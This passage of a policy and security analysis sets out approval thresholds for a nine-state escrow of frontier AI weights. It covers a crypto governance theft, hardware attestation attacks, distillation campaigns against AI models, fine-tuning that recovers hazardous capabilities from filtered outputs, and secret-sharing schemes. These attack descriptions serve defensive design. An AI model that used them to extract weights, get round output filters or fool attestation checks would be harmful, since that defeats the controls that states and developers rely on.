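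Approvals on Solana normally expire within about 90 seconds. The thief used a durable nonce, which keeps a signed approval valid until whoever controls the nonce account cancels it. At least two council members had apparently signed by 23 March. Four days later, Drift moved to a new council because a member was changing, and the move invalidated those approvals. By 30 March the thief had two approvals from the new council. BlockSec suggests that the move may have helped the thief, since signers expect administrative requests during a council change.

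On 1 April the thief submitted two prepared transactions in quick succession. The first proposed the transfer of control and recorded one approval, and the second added the other approval and carried out the transfer. As administrator, the thief made the exchange accept a nearly worthless token as security for loans, set the token's price and raised the withdrawal limits. Four Pillars points out that one transaction was enough to disable the price check, the cap on its value as security and the withdrawal limits.

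These protections had looked separate, but anyone with administrator control could remove them all. Drift had no higher threshold for the thief to avoid. Its mistake was to let two of its five members give someone control of everything at once, with no delay in which the other three could react.

Accounts differ on when the delay disappeared. TRM Labs' *North Korean Hackers Attack Drift Protocol In USD 285 Million Heist* (2026) says the move on 27 March removed it. Range's *Inside the Drift Exploit* agrees and describes the earlier delay as "typically 24 to 72" hours, which sounds more like an industry norm than Drift's own setting. BlockSec and Four Pillars say only that the delay was zero at the time of the theft. The security firm SlowMist, cited in ChainCatcher's *Slow Fog*, says Drift set no delay for the new council, but this does not show that the old council had one. If TRM Labs and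 Range are right, a routine change of members also removed a safeguard unrelated to membership.

BlockSec put the loss at $285.3 million, and Drift later listed $295.7 million in stolen assets. TRM Labs thinks North Korean hackers were probably responsible, but Four Pillars considers the evidence too mixed to say.

Drift plans to add a delay and alerts to all critical administrative actions before it reopens. Four Pillars recommends a delay of at least 48 hours. Signers will have to check each request outside the program they sign with and stop using durable nonces. A higher threshold would also have helped. With the illustrative error rates, a two-of-five rule lets through 8 per cent of bad requests and a three-of-five rule 0.9 per cent. Both figures are too low for a case like Drift's, because the thief could choose whom to deceive and try again after a setback.

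### Thresholds for changing thresholds

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, has a rule against one such back door in CloudHSM, its service for renting hardware key vaults. Administrators set one quorum for managing users and another for changing quorums, and the first must not exceed the second. Otherwise, a group too small to manage users might lower that requirement and then manage them anyway. An example in the documentation starts with quorums that break this rule, two for managing users and one for changing quorums, and shows how to raise the second to two.

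Changing a threshold for the escrow should take at least as many votes as the threshold itself. Raising one should also take as many votes as the new level. Otherwise, seven states could require unanimity for release over the objections of the other two. Requiring seven votes for changes would let three states keep a rule that no longer works, but changes are rarely urgent, so the other states can try again. If absences and mistakes are independent from one vote to the next, a seven-vote rule would block a justified change three times in a row only about 2 per cent of the time.

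CloudHSM's rule may leave a route in the other direction. According to AWS, managing users includes creating accounts and changing passwords. If managing users takes two administrators and changing quorums takes three, two administrators could create a third and use the new account's approval to change the quorum, provided that approval counts straight away. When two actions each make the other possible, both effectively have the lower threshold, so the safest setting is the same number for both.

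The nine states would face this problem when replacing the credentials that members use to sign their votes. If five states could replace the credentials of two others, they could cast seven votes. Admitting two obedient allies could have a similar effect. Requiring seven votes to replace credentials would stop five states from taking over the votes of others. But a state that lost its credential could not vote on replacing it, so any two of the other eight could keep it from voting by refusing to approve a replacement.

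A threshold also has to be one that the members won't vote to change. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000) describes a constitution as a pair of numbers, (s, S), where ordinary decisions take s votes and changing s takes S votes. It calls the pair self-stable if no other threshold would get the S votes needed to replace s.

California had an unstable pair of voting thresholds until 2000. School bond and tax measures needed two-thirds of the vote, but a simple majority could change that requirement. Proposition 39 lowered it to 55 per cent. The proposition passed with 53.4 per cent, which would not have been enough to pass a school bond under either the old rule or the new one.

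In Barbera and Jackson's model, members choose a threshold before they know how they will vote on a proposal. Each knows only how likely it is to support one, and wants the outcome to match its vote as often as possible. If an odd number of members are all equally likely to support proposals, simple majority is the only rule they would not vote to replace when it is used as both s and S. This holds even if all of them are very cautious, because each is more likely to be in the larger group than the smaller one.

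Members may want different thresholds if some are more likely than others to support a release. Suppose five of the nine states each have a 99 per cent chance of supporting a release, and the other four each have a 1 per cent chance. In the model, the five eager states would prefer a threshold of three, and the four cautious ones would prefer seven.

| Votes needed to change the release threshold | Release thresholds that would survive |
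|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | None |
| 5 | 3 |
| 6 or more | Any from 3 to 7 |

If changing the release threshold took four votes, the eager states would lower it to three, the cautious states would raise it back to seven, and neither group could stop the other. If changing it took five votes, the eager states would lower it and the cautious states could not raise it again. With these states, a seven-vote release threshold can last only if changing it takes at least six votes.

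The model treats an unwanted refusal as just as bad as an unwanted release, so it can help predict whether a threshold will last but not whether it is wise. Barbera and Jackson call constitutions that use one number for everything "dangerously simplistic" because some groups have no single threshold that would last. In one five-member example, four members would lower a threshold of four to three, three would then lower it to two, and the other two would raise it back to three.

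The states also need a rule for changing S, and the simplest is to require S votes for that too. Otherwise, a smaller group could start by lowering S. Under a draft EU constitution, governments could likewise replace unanimity with a qualified majority in a policy area only by a unanimous decision. But governments can sometimes leave a unanimity rule in place and act under a different rule, as they did with the freeze on Russian assets.

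### Software updates and the custodian

If five states can install a new program on the escrow's device, they can install one that gives them the weights. Updates should therefore take as many votes as release. Some attested hardware can help enforce this by locking a stored key to the exact program that stored it. After an update, the new program could not read the key until seven states had checked the program and supplied their shares again. Intel's SGX has this option, but it can also lock the key to whoever signs the software. The states would need to avoid that setting, since the signer could write an update that reads the key.

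Requiring seven votes for an update would slow repairs. In the earlier night-time emergency, this rule would block 77 per cent of justified updates, and a known flaw might remain unfixed while the states tried to reach each other. A smaller group could be allowed to switch the device off in the meantime. Hospitals would temporarily lose access, but that is better than leaving a faulty device running with the key inside.

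Another option is to let five states approve an update, then wait ten days and cancel it if any three object. This is like a seven-vote rule in which silence counts as consent. Absent members would no longer block useful repairs, but a harmful update would pass unless three states noticed the problem, which would be hard for governments without specialists who can examine the program.

A human custodian creates a similar route. If five states can appoint the person who holds the key, they can choose someone who will give them the weights. Appointing a custodian should therefore take seven votes too, although three states could then block every candidate and leave nobody to answer queries. The states could reduce this risk by choosing a deputy in advance, also with seven votes. Dismissing a custodian could safely take fewer votes if the deputy took over automatically, because the states that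 dismissed the custodian could not choose the replacement.

### Emergency powers

An emergency rule usually replaces a slow procedure with a faster one, so declaring an emergency makes available every action the faster procedure allows. Suppose four states can declare an emergency, after which five can update the device. The effective threshold for release is then five, even if an ordinary update takes seven. Requiring members to state that an emergency exists does little to prevent this, as Polygon showed when it used its fast route for a regular change.

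The safest emergency powers can only make the weights harder to reach, for example by pausing all queries. But a pause cannot repair a device or replace stolen shares, so the states might have to keep the escrow closed until seven of them could meet.

Restarting after a pause also needs care. If the device resumes with the same program, members and thresholds, the pause has not opened a new route. But if technicians have to reload the software or restore a backup, whoever controls the recovery may gain powers they normally lack. Those steps should keep their usual thresholds, even though this makes the outage longer.

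### Stored approvals

A threshold offers much less protection if someone can collect approvals gradually. Suppose each of the nine states has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving a release each time it is asked, and the requester asks ten times. If each request needs seven new approvals, the chance that any of the ten succeeds is about 0.003 per cent. If approvals never expire and the requester can combine them across requests, the chance rises to 34 per cent, because each state has a 65 per cent chance of having approved at least once. Real governments would not make ten independent decisions, but persistent requesters would still have an advantage.

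Approvals should therefore expire, and any state should be able to withdraw its own before the release. They should also lapse whenever the members, thresholds or software change. A short expiry period could be a problem for a government that needs two months to consult its parliament, but the states could finish their debates first and then all sign in the same week.

Solana's developers are considering a stricter remedy. A draft published on 5 November would end these long-lived approvals for everyone (EconoTimes, *Solana Draft Would End Durable Nonces No Earlier Than May 5, 2027*, 2026). Exchanges and custodians would then have to rethink how they sign transactions offline (Brooks, *Solana weighs durable nonce removal after Drift exploit*, 2026). Keeping a signing key offline protects it from hackers, but carrying an approval to and from an offline device takes time, so very short expiry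 times could discourage the practice.

Someone might also use an approval for an action the signers did not intend. OpenZeppelin's *The Notorious Bug Digest 9* gives the example of an account with two rules. The strict rule requires three of five signatures and limits daily spending, while the loose rule requires one signature and has no limit. Three people sign a payment, expecting the strict rule to apply. Because their signatures do not cover the choice of rule, the person who submits the payment can switch to the loose one and avoid the limit.

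In an escrow, an approval to "run this program on the weights" could become a back door to release, because the program might print out the weights instead of answering a hospital's questions. Each approval should identify the exact program, action, recipient, rule and expiry date. The states would have to sign again whenever one of these changed, which seems a small burden for an action as serious as release.

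### Splitting a large request

Suppose a researcher needs approval from five states to copy 1 per cent of the weights for study, while releasing the whole model needs approval from seven. A hundred small requests, each for a different 1 per cent, would release the whole model with only five states' approval. Different researchers could make the requests and combine their copies. The model-splitting experiments suggested that even an incomplete copy could be useful to them.

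The device could keep a running total across all recipients and require seven votes once that total reached, say, 2 per cent of the weights. Unlike a wallet's daily spending limit, this total could never reset, because recipients cannot give back what they have copied. The first few research projects might therefore use up the allowance, and later ones would need seven votes however useful they were. A limit on copied weights would also not stop users from training a copy of the model on its answers.

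## Should inference access need fewer approvals than release?

The nine states can count a hospital's queries, record who sent them and later stop answering them, but they can do none of this once they release the weights. On the earlier illustrative figures, a five-vote rule for queries would also block only 2 per cent of justified requests, compared with 26 per cent under a seven-vote rule.

The lower threshold matters most to a state that joined because it feared being cut off. If access takes seven of the nine votes, any three of the other eight members can block it, and a government would be unwise to run its hospitals on a service that three rivals could end. If access takes five votes, blocking it would take five of the other eight.

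This argument assumes that the weights stay inside the machine and that ending access undoes most of what that access allowed. Research and events in 2025 and 2026 give reasons to doubt both assumptions.

### Attested key release

Joint computation on shares is too slow for a frontier model, so the practical alternative is attested key release. Members send the key to a machine only after it has proved which program it runs. The nine states could do it like this:

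1. Staff at the data centre load the encrypted weights and start a program that the members have approved. The processor computes a hash of the program as it loads.
2. The processor signs the hash with a key that its manufacturer vouches for. The AI chips add a signed report of their own.
3. Each member checks the signatures and compares the hash with that of the program it inspected.
4. Seven members send their key shares, encrypted so that only the machine's protected memory can read them. The program rebuilds the key there and decrypts the weights.
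5. Five members sign a grant that names a user, a quota and an expiry date.
6. The program answers that user's queries until the grant runs out. Only the answers leave the machine.

Loading the key requires approval from seven members, but each later grant requires only five because the program already has the key and just counts signatures. Current servers have most of the necessary hardware. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), they can encrypt weights, prompts and answers as they move between the main processor and the AI chips, and from one AI chip to another.

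In a design from NVIDIA, a key broker service releases the decryption key once the hardware has passed its checks. This suits a company that owns its model, but in the escrow the broker would be an additional custodian holding the whole key.

Sending shares directly to the machine avoids the broker but makes restarts harder. A power cut erases the protected memory, so seven members have to send their shares again. On the illustrative figures, the first attempt would fail about a quarter of the time. The machine could store a copy of the key that only the approved program can read, but that copy would stay in one country, protected only by the chip.

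### Attacks by whoever holds the machine

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) spent under $1,000 to build a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. They used the device to extract attestation keys from Intel machines with fully trusted status. An attacker with one of these keys can sign a false report about what a machine is running. They also ran AI workloads without any protection while passing NVIDIA's attestation.

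In the escrow, seven states could check a forged report, find valid signatures and no sign of a problem, and send their shares to a machine that saved the plaintext weights.

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) reduced the cost of parts to $159. Someone can install their device in minutes and then carry out the rest of the attack through software. On Intel servers, it let them read a protected program's memory without changing its attestation status, and forge attestation for their own program. They list technicians, suppliers and authorities that can compel a data centre to let them in among those who might get the necessary access. A state would have that power over an escrow machine on its territory.

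Chip makers do not promise to stop such physical attacks. Intel (2025) treats them as outside the scope of its protections, and Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot fix the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. Protecting the weights therefore also requires guards and locked rooms. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that the attacks require a device on the machine itself, so machines in tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack.

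Guards are not enough if the operator is dishonest. *Mior* (2026) presents a software-only attack on AMD servers. It let an operator who controls the system software read and change protected memory, or forge attestation reports. The states would have to watch who administers the machine as well as who enters the room.

They also need to know which machine they are connected to. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a protocol for connecting to attested machines. An attacker could show a user a genuine server's attestation while diverting the user's data to a compromised server, because the protocol checks the software but not the server's location. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the diversion.

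As one remedy, Chuang and colleagues suggest listing individual processors known to be in secure places and sending secrets only to those. Inspectors from several states could watch the installation, record each processor's identity and return without warning to look for added parts. This would work far better at a neutral site than in a building where the host decides when inspectors may enter. But Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against well-resourced states.

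Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reaches a similar conclusion about controls on how people use a finished model. Fifteen of the twenty controls reviewed have commercial technology behind them, but none is adequate when a highly capable state runs the model. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose stronger hardware, with a sealed enclosure around the AI chip that erases the chip's secrets if anyone tampers with the enclosure. They are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security.

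### Copying a model through its answers

A user without physical access to the machine can still copy some of a model's capabilities through distillation, which involves sending the model a large number of prompts and training another model on the answers. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, and the method also works on other people's models.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

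*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the US security think tank CNAS, cites an estimate that these exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. It notes that distillation gets around the security that companies have built for their weights, because it does not require the weights. In September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory (2026) and said that distillation had significantly shortened the companies' development times and lowered their training costs.

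It is harder to establish how much capability carries over. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek's R1 model with smaller models that learned from its answers, using AIME and MATH, which test mathematics, and GPQA, which tests advanced science.

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
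| Distilled | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest distilled model came within ten percentage points of R1 on every test, while the smallest scored less than half as high as R1 on AIME. Distilled models may also do worse outside the popular benchmarks. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a developer get close to broad frontier capabilities with several times less computing power, but doesn't fully make up for having ten times less.

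Nathan Lambert, the AI researcher behind the token estimate, is more sceptical. His *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* argues that another model's answers are useful for starting work in a new field, but that much more training is needed afterwards. Distillation also matters less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The US agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks the timing makes it unlikely that Fable 5 had any effect.

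Neither side can settle this with public evidence. CNAS explains that a proper test would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The agencies and the US laboratories also have an interest in making the problem look serious, though the accused companies presumably would not have made so much effort without expecting some benefit.

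Hiding the model's reasoning may not do much to prevent copying. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a campaign that extracted hidden reasoning through ordinary interactions, without breaking any encryption. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that some defences appear to work when the copied model is tested immediately, but fail once its developer trains it further. Simple attacks using easily available data improved the copied model's reasoning as much as attacks that extracted the full hidden reasoning.

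Inference access is only partly reversible, because the states can stop further use of the model but can't take back the answers users already have. Someone could use those answers to train a distilled model. That is still a smaller loss than a release, because the developer has to pay for training and may end up with a worse model than the original.

Escrowed weights also need less protection as they age. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by about four months on average since January 2026. If that continues, an approval threshold that suits a new model could be too strict for the same model a year later.

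### Harm without a copy

Some harmful uses need only a few answers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes romance scammers who used ChatGPT to write messages to their victims. Someone trying to break into a bank might need the model to find only one flaw in the bank's software. Any quota high enough for useful work would also allow such uses, and ending access afterwards would not recover the stolen money.

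Filters on requests and answers help, but they check each exchange separately. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that training an open model on permitted answers closed about 40 per cent of its gap in a hazardous capability.

The five-vote rule should therefore apply only to access with the filters on. A defence ministry might have a good reason to ask for their removal, just as Anthropic gave selected partners a model with fewer safeguards. But that request is much riskier than a hospital's and should need more votes. Otherwise five states could approve a harmless-sounding grant and switch off the filters later.

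### Four kinds of access

The states can compare grants by asking what a user would still have if the others ended access tomorrow.

| Grant | What the user could keep | Votes suggested by the illustrative figures |
|---|---|---|
| Capped queries at a neutral site | A limited number of answers | 5 |
| Unlimited queries at a neutral site | Enough answers to train a rival model | 6 |
| Fine-tuning at a neutral site | Answers from a model that may have lost its safeguards | 6 |
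| Hosting on a member's own soil | Possibly the weights | 7 |

The six-vote threshold for unlimited queries comes from the damage ratios used earlier. If a wrongful release does 10,000 times as much damage as a wrongful block, the best threshold for release is seven votes. Six votes are then best for unlimited queries if wrongly granting them does between about 1 and 29 per cent as much damage as a wrongful release, and five are enough if it does 0.1 per cent as much. Nobody has measured this percentage, but the distillation evidence suggests that 0.1 per cent is too low for a new frontier model.

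Fine-tuning means training the model further on the user's own data. A health ministry might want to do this to make the model follow national guidelines. Ansari notes that fine-tuning removes controls built into the model, although controls outside it, such as a separate filter, can remain. The states could insist on testing the altered model before anyone uses it, which might justify requiring only five votes. They should also keep its weights in the escrow, because an altered model is mostly the original and giving the user a copy would amount to a release.

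Hosting is the grant closest to release. The host controls the building, the staff and the police, and researchers have extracted secrets from this kind of hardware with equipment that costs less than a laptop. If five states can approve hosting, they can probably give the host the weights, whatever the stated release threshold. Seven votes seems right for hosting until independent teams with full physical access have tried and failed to extract secrets from the hardware.

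A neutral site doesn't remove this problem entirely, because every data centre is in some country. The states could choose a host country outside the escrow and post guards from several members, including at least three that would normally oppose a release. Those three could already block a release by vote, so it makes sense to let them watch the machine closely.

### Limits and what they cost

A quota has to apply to each member as a whole, not to each account. The campaigns Anthropic reported averaged about 670 exchanges per account, so a cap of 1,000 each would have allowed most of that traffic if the users had spread it evenly. Anthropic also found that new accounts replaced banned ones, and that a single network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Five states could still pool their quotas, so the escrow would also need a limit on their combined use.

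The size of a useful quota is the bigger difficulty. Epoch AI says that about four billion tokens can be enough to distil R1. A hospital receiving 10,000 answers a day, each of 1,000 tokens, would reach that total in 400 days. A public service giving a million people ten such answers a day would reach it in under ten hours. The hospital's answers would mostly be about medicine, making them a poor basis for a general copy, while the public service's would cover almost everything. A quota can therefore keep a hospital's access well short of release, but not a whole country's.

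A limit on the data leaving the site works better against theft of the weights themselves. Suppose the only cable out of the building can carry one gigabyte a day. That is enough for about 250,000 answers of 1,000 tokens, but a thief would need 2,000 days to send out all two terabytes of weights. Models often still work when each weight is rounded to a quarter of its original size, which would cut this to about 500 days. The same cable could carry four billion tokens of answers in 16 days, so the limit would do little against distillation. (Scher and Thiergart suggest a similar limit for another purpose, to let a group of chips answer text queries while preventing it from joining a large training run.)

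These limits cause the most trouble when a member urgently needs the model. In an epidemic, a health service might use up its monthly quota in a week and then have to ask rivals for more. The states could approve an emergency reserve in advance, but members would have an incentive to describe every busy month as an emergency.

Monitoring inference could also compromise members' privacy. Anthropic detected the distillation campaigns partly by noticing thousands of similar prompts from coordinated accounts, but a government won't want eight other governments reading its questions. Anthropic has outlined a system for confidential inference that would protect both the user's data and the model. CNAS notes that cloud companies' privacy promises can already prevent developers from seeing signs of distillation. The escrow's program could look for suspicious patterns inside the machine and report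 only totals, but the members would have to agree on what counts as suspicious before seeing any examples.

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that when a company suspects distillation, it should subtly alter its answers to make them less useful for training. That would be a bad idea for an escrow, because if the program mistook a hospital for a rival laboratory, doctors would receive worse answers without knowing it. Refusing the query openly would be safer.

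Expiry dates prevent a forgotten grant from running for years, but every renewal is another chance for absent or mistaken members to cut off a user. On the illustrative figures, monthly renewals would interrupt justified access about three times a year under a seven-vote rule and about once every four years under a five-vote rule. Members could hold the renewal vote well before the old grant expires, leaving time for a second vote if the first fails. If the two votes were independent, both would fail only about 0.04 per cent of the time under the five-vote rule.

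### Standing access or access by vote

The states could instead give each member standing access, which continues until enough of them vote to suspend it. If every state votes, this can be equivalent to access that members must vote to renew. With nine members, if renewal and suspension each need five votes, five states can end access either by refusing to renew it or by voting to suspend it. In general, requiring k of n votes to renew access is equivalent to requiring n − k + 1 votes to suspend it.

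When governments are too distracted to vote, access that must be renewed by vote can lapse, while standing access continues until members vote to suspend it. Suppose four of nine states support a member's access, three oppose it and two do not answer. Four votes would be too few to renew the access, and three would be too few to suspend it.

Suppose the states vote once a month under a five-vote rule, with the same error rates. They would wrongly suspend standing access about once in 90 years, but would wrongly interrupt access that needs monthly renewal once every four years. If access has become harmful, however, a vote to suspend it fails 2 per cent of the time, whereas a vote to renew it passes only 0.09 per cent of the time. Standing access is therefore better for a hospital system that people depend on every day, and renewal for a user the members barely know.

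This suggests giving members an inference quota by right and having outsiders apply for temporary access. Each member state could then plan around guaranteed access, which was its reason for joining. Larger quotas, fine-tuning and hosting would still need votes. Whether a few states should be able to pause access in an emergency is a separate question, and the answer depends on how easily the others can restore it.

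Petrie and colleagues describe a stronger guarantee, in which a leading developer could place its model on secure hardware that another state controls. That state would have "irrevocable private black box access" but could not change or spread the model. This could reassure a country that fears falling behind a rival. However, the main argument for a low threshold is that members can withdraw access if they made a mistake, which they could not do here. This kind of access should therefore need as many votes as release.

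Even standing access can depend on votes about other matters, such as software updates. Petrie and colleagues suggest that their chips could stop working unless they receive an update regularly, such as every three months. If updates take seven votes, any three states could end another member's access by refusing to sign the next one, even though suspending that member would take five votes. The states could avoid this by letting five members extend the existing version for another three months, but the machine would keep running with any flaw the update would have fixed.

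## Who should be able to re-key the escrow or admit a member?

Suppose a spy copies one of the nine key shares. Anyone working with the spy then needs six more shares instead of seven, and can take years to collect them. The states can respond with any of three operations, all of which people call re-keying:

| Operation | Key | Shares | Encrypted file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refreshing | Same | New, for the same members and threshold | Same |
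| Resharing | Same | New, possibly for other members or another threshold | Same |
| Fresh encryption | New | New | New |

### Refreshing

In 1995, Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues described in *Proactive Secret Sharing* how members can replace their shares without changing the secret. Each member draws a random polynomial that equals zero at x = 0 and sends every member one point on it. The members add the points they receive to their old shares, which moves the shares to a new curve:

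f_new(x) = f(x) + z₁(x) + z₂(x) + … + z₉(x), where every zᵢ(0) = 0.

The two curves meet at x = 0, so the key stays the same. They differ elsewhere, so a thief with four old shares and three new ones cannot combine them.

Herzberg and colleagues give the example of a secret that has to last five years. If its holders refresh their shares every week, a thief has one week, instead of five years, to break into enough places. Suppose a thief has a 10 per cent chance each year of copying any given share held by the nine states, independently of the others. If the states never refresh their shares, the thief has a 2.9 per cent chance of getting seven within five years. If they refresh once a year and erase their old shares, the chance falls to about 0.0015 per cent. Real thefts would be less independent, because a flaw in one brand of vault could expose several shares at once.

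Seven members have to take part in a refresh, even if nobody has to vote on it. If only five adopted new shares and erased their old ones, there would be five shares on the new curve and four on the old, and the key would be lost. *PIVOT* (Sharma and Srivastava, 2026) describes a protocol that guards against this for servers that use a shared key for many years. The servers keep using their old shares until a threshold number of them have committed to the new ones, and they erase the old shares only after switching.

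### Resharing, step by step

Refreshing cannot add a member or change the threshold. Desmedt and Jajodia (1997), in *Redistributing secret shares to new access structures and its applications*, solved this by having each old holder split its own share. The earlier example works here too, with a secret of 7, arithmetic modulo 11, and shares of 10, 2 and 5, any two of which recover the secret. Suppose the members want to admit a fourth, and the first two do the work:

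1. Each of the two hides its share in a new random line. The first uses 10 + 4x and the second 2 + x.
2. Each sends every member of the new group one point on its line.
3. Each new holder combines its two pieces. The old shares recover the secret as 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, or 7 modulo 11, so the new holders use the same weights. They double the first piece and subtract the second.
4. Everyone erases the old shares and the pieces.

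| | Holder 1 | Holder 2 | Holder 3 | Holder 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piece from the first old member | 3 | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Piece from the second old member | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| New share | 3 | 10 | 6 | 2 |

The new shares lie on the line 7 + 7x, so any two of them recover 7, although nobody calculated 7 along the way. With random parabolas instead of lines, the new threshold would have been three. To admit a tenth state to the escrow, seven old holders would each send ten pieces.

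Wong, Wang and Wing prove in *Verifiable Secret Redistribution for Archive Systems* that too few old shares and too few new shares reveal nothing about the secret, even when combined. If six shares are too few under both the old and new thresholds, six states could not recover the key by combining their six old shares with their six new ones.

### Catching a false share

An old member could sabotage a resharing by sending pieces that do not lie on one line, so different groups would later recover different keys. It could also send consistent pieces of the wrong number. *Giskard* (2026), a design for combining results from many computers, guards against both.

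The second trick is harder to notice. If the first member had started from 9 instead of 10, the new shares would still have fitted together, but they would have recovered 5 instead of 7. The members might not discover this until they had erased the old shares and tried to use the key. A single state could therefore destroy the escrow while appearing to help maintain it.

Wong and colleagues found that the 1997 protocol allowed this, and added two checks. Both use a calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse, such as raising a number to a secret power and keeping the remainder. The small example can use powers of 2 modulo 23. At the start, every member records 2⁷ = 13 as a fingerprint of the secret. During the resharing, the first old member publishes 2¹⁰ = 12 for its share and 2⁴ = 16 for the slope of its line. The second publishes 2² = 4 for its share and 2¹ = 2 for its slope.

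The new holders first check that their pieces lie on the published lines. Holder 2 received a 7 from the first member, so 2⁷ should equal 12 × 16², and both are 13 modulo 23. They then check that the old shares belong to the right secret. Doubling one share and subtracting the other corresponds to squaring one fingerprint and dividing by the other. This gives 12² ÷ 4 = 36, or 13 modulo 23, which matches the secret's fingerprint. A member that started from 9 would have to publish 2⁹ = 6, and 6² ÷ 4 = 9 does not match.

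In practice the numbers are hundreds of digits long, so ordinary computers cannot work out the secret from a fingerprint. A large enough quantum computer could, which matters for an escrow meant to last decades. Herzberg and colleagues mention an alternative whose published values reveal nothing about the secret, no matter how powerful the attacker's computer is.

A protocol can detect that a holder lied without identifying which one. Wong and colleagues suggest retrying with a different group of old holders, but if two of the nine states lie, 35 of the 36 possible groups of seven include at least one of them. In PIVOT, each old holder must prove that its pieces come from a share the group has already certified, so anyone can see who cheated. However, Sharma and Srivastava's security proof covers only participants that follow the protocol while trying to learn more than they should, not participants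 that lie.

### Old shares and old files

After a refresh, a thief with seven old shares can still recover the key. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026), a design for signing messages jointly, describes old shares as useless at that point, but this is true only if the thief has six or fewer.

Some members therefore have to erase their old shares. Desmedt and Jajodia show that erasure by n − k + 1 holders is enough, which for the escrow means three, leaving at most six old shares. So any three states that oppose a release can protect themselves by erasing their own shares, without trusting the other six. This protection fails only if someone had already copied their shares.

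Proving the erasure to anyone else is harder, because anyone who obtains an ordinary share can copy it and store the copy. *Secret Sharing with Certified Deletion* (Bartusek and Raizes, 2024) points out this problem and proposes shares made of quantum states, which the holder can destroy in a way that others can verify. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (Kalai and Raizes, 2026) does the same for encrypted data, and lets the owner use an ordinary computer while the server does the quantum work. The escrow would need quantum memory at every site that could preserve these states for years, so the member governments will probably have to rely on inspections and self-interest instead.

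If members suspect that seven old shares survive, they can encrypt the weights again under a new key. Whether this helps depends on what else survives:

| What survives | After refreshing or resharing | After fresh encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Six old shares or fewer | Safe | Safe |
| Seven old shares, but no file encrypted under the old key | Cannot happen, because the current file still uses that key | Safe |
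| Seven old shares and a file encrypted under the old key | Exposed | Exposed |

Fresh encryption is therefore most useful against a thief who has collected shares but not yet reached the file. It does little against seven member states that want to keep their old powers, since each already stores a copy of the file. Geihs, Karvelas and colleagues (2017) similarly note in *PROPYLA* that once an outside attacker has a copy of an encrypted file, nobody can strengthen the encryption on that copy, and the attacker can wait for better computers to break it.

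Re-encrypting the weights is also risky, because some machine has to decrypt them first, and whoever controls that machine could keep the plaintext. Re-encryption should therefore require as many votes as a release. The states could instead add a second layer of encryption without exposing the weights, but that adds a second key they could lose. Sharma and Srivastava count avoiding re-encryption as an advantage of resharing, particularly for large files with many copies.

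### Packing the membership

Suppose a custodian or a device counts the votes, any five of the nine states can admit a member, and a release takes seven votes. Five states that want a release can admit two allies to reach seven votes, even if the other four vote against every step.

A proportional rule makes this slower. If a release takes seven-ninths of the members, rounded up, each ally adds one vote to the group but also adds seven-ninths of a vote to the requirement. The group gains only two-ninths of a vote per admission, so it needs nine allies to make up the two votes it lacks. It then has 14 of 18 votes, exactly as many as the rule requires. In general, a group of a states among n members needs at least

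m = (qn − a) / (1 − q)

admissions, rounded up, where q is the fraction required for release.

| States that can admit a member | Allies needed if release takes 7 votes | Allies needed if release takes seven-ninths |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 14 |
| 5 | 2 | 9 |
| 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 |

Nine compliant allies would be hard to find, and the other members would notice the attempt to admit them. If the escrow admitted at most one member a year, the five states would need nine years under the proportional rule and two under the fixed rule.

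A fixed number of approvals also becomes less suitable as membership grows, even if nobody is plotting. Desmedt and Jajodia use the United Nations as an example. It began with 51 members, so a majority was 26, and it now has 193. If 26 votes were still enough, fewer than one member in seven could act for all of them.

Under plain key sharing, five states cannot add new members to help them release the weights. *A Share-Correctable Protocol for the Shamir Threshold Scheme* (Tso, Miao and colleagues, 2005) describes how existing holders can enrol a participant without the original dealer, but with a seven-of-nine key, seven holders must take part. Five states can call a new state a member, and a device may even count that state's vote on hospital queries, but they cannot give it a share that helps with a release.

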